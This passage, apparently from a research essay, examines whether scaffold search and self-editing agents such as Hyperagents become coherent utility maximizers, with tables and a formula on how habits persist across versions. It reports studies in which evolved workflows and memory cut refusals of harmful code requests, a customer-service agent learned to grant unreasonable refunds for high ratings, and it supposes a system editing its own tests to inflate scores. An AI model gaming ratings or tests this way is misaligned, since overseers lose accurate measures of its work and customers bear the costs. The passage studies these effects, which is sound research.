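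For the first job, the meta agent began with superficial instructions, such as telling the task agent to be rigorous. Later versions divided the review into stages, with checklists and explicit criteria. One edit made the task agent accept 94 percent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. The meta agent recorded this as an overcorrection and wrote a new procedure that used fixed thresholds and rejected borderline papers by default. Applying one threshold to every paper makes the agent more consistent, as a fixed price per life does for the hospital administrator, but it doesn't give the agent a ranking of anything other than papers.

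A planner that maximizes expected utility also needs a source of utilities. If that source is the base model, the planner can follow its formula perfectly and still choose inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies systems that turn a person's description of what they want into data for a decision procedure. A consistent model's dollar values for single items should match the compensation it gives when comparing two priced offers. The judgments failed this kind of test.

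A proposer also needs a reason to write a general decision procedure, since a narrow rule usually fixes the failures it reads about. A developer who explicitly asked for an agent with one objective across all tasks might get one in a single edit, but that coherence would come from the developer's request and not from any general tendency of scaffold search.

### When gains add up over versions

One search may be too weak to remove a slightly harmful habit, but an agent may go through hundreds of versions. Whether repeated selection removes the habit depends on how often it comes back. Let a be the chance that a new version loses the habit, and b the chance that a version without it gets it back. If the first version has the habit, the chance that the agent is free of it after k further versions is

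a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^k].

With a set at 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Chance that the habit returns, per version | After 10 versions | After 50 versions | After 200 versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 38% | 80% | 83% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

After ten versions, the three cases look similar. After 200, the habit is almost certainly gone if developers always keep the improvement, but there is only a 50% chance that it is gone if the agent regains it as easily as it loses it. Regression tests help by stopping old faults from returning, as long as the faults are large enough for a test to catch. A new base model can bring back habits that came from the weights, and can make old scaffold code useless.

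The selection criteria also have to stay stable. If one customer rewards speed and the next rewards caution, an edit that survives the first round of selection may not survive the second. When many developers work separately, their gains combine only if they copy successful code, or if customers move to better products and developers build on those. Customers also choose by price and convenience, which would weaken any selection for coherence.

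Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, criticize most self-improving agents for relying on fixed, human-designed loops. A fixed loop may limit an agent's progress, but it also keeps the selection criteria stable, so one round of selection is less likely to work against the next.

### An optimizer that edits itself

*Hyperagents* is a useful test of accumulation because its system can improve its own method of making improvements. The system keeps every earlier version in an archive and chooses which one to modify partly by score. The table shows each method's median score on unseen test tasks across five runs.

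| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Without the archive, each new version replaced the last even if it was worse. The lower scores in that condition support the idea that selection depends on keeping earlier improvements. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it failed to answer in the required format, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

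One of the meta agents wrote a program that recorded the score of every version and compared the average of the last five with the average of the five before. The meta agents also kept notes on which changes had worked and why. Zhang and colleagues then moved meta agents from these runs to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and prevented them from editing themselves further. Within 50 iterations, these meta agents produced task agents with a median score of 0.630, while the original meta agent's median was still zero. Moving the meta agent without its old task agent gave almost the same result.

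The advantage was mostly a head start. After 200 iterations of self-editing, the system reached 0.640 starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier study of repeated optimization was also too small to show whether gains compound.

A meta agent that tracks its score over dozens of versions is pursuing a long-term goal, which makes it look more like a utility maximizer than most task agents do. But the experimenters chose that goal, and the agent's tools worked equally well when they gave it a different job. In the main experiments, the system also couldn't change the tests or the rule for choosing which version to modify. If it could edit the tests, it might raise its score by making them easier, and later rounds would no longer select for the original goal.

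### Behaviour that changes as agents evolve

A search can change behaviour that its score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow, a program that searches over workflows, to improve a coding agent for 20 iterations while keeping its base model fixed. They then tested the original agent and the best new one on requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

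The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three solutions and chose one, but the selection step sometimes picked a detailed harmful program over a harmless simulation. If three independent attempts each had a 36.3 percent chance of refusing, and the workflow always picked an attempt that complied when there was one, it would refuse 4.8 percent of the time. That is close to the observed 5.6 percent, though real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. A selection step that passes over refusals could therefore explain the change in behaviour without a new goal or more coherent preferences.

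Memory can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues let an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B collect lessons from three rounds of software repair. With those lessons in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of harmful requests, down from 99.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat the lessons only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

In another experiment, a customer service agent kept records of 100 simulated exchanges. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was offering refunds much too freely. The agent may have become a more consistent maximizer of ratings, or it may only have been copying an example that worked. An experimenter could test which by changing which action earns high ratings and seeing whether the agent switches.

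None of these experiments measured preference consistency or goal pursuit before and after a scaffold search. Shao and colleagues came closest, but they measured safety, which can decline without any change in an agent's coherence.

A direct test would need fairly little data. Researchers could run the same base model in the original scaffold and the winning one, and give both agents the same pairwise choices. If cycles fell from 2 percent of triads to 1 percent, about 1,200 independent triads per scaffold would put the difference at two standard errors. By comparison, detecting a one-point difference in task scores can take 15,000 attempts per candidate. The choices would have to come up during ordinary work, including kinds of work that the search never scored, because premise 4 is about how the agent behaves in that work.
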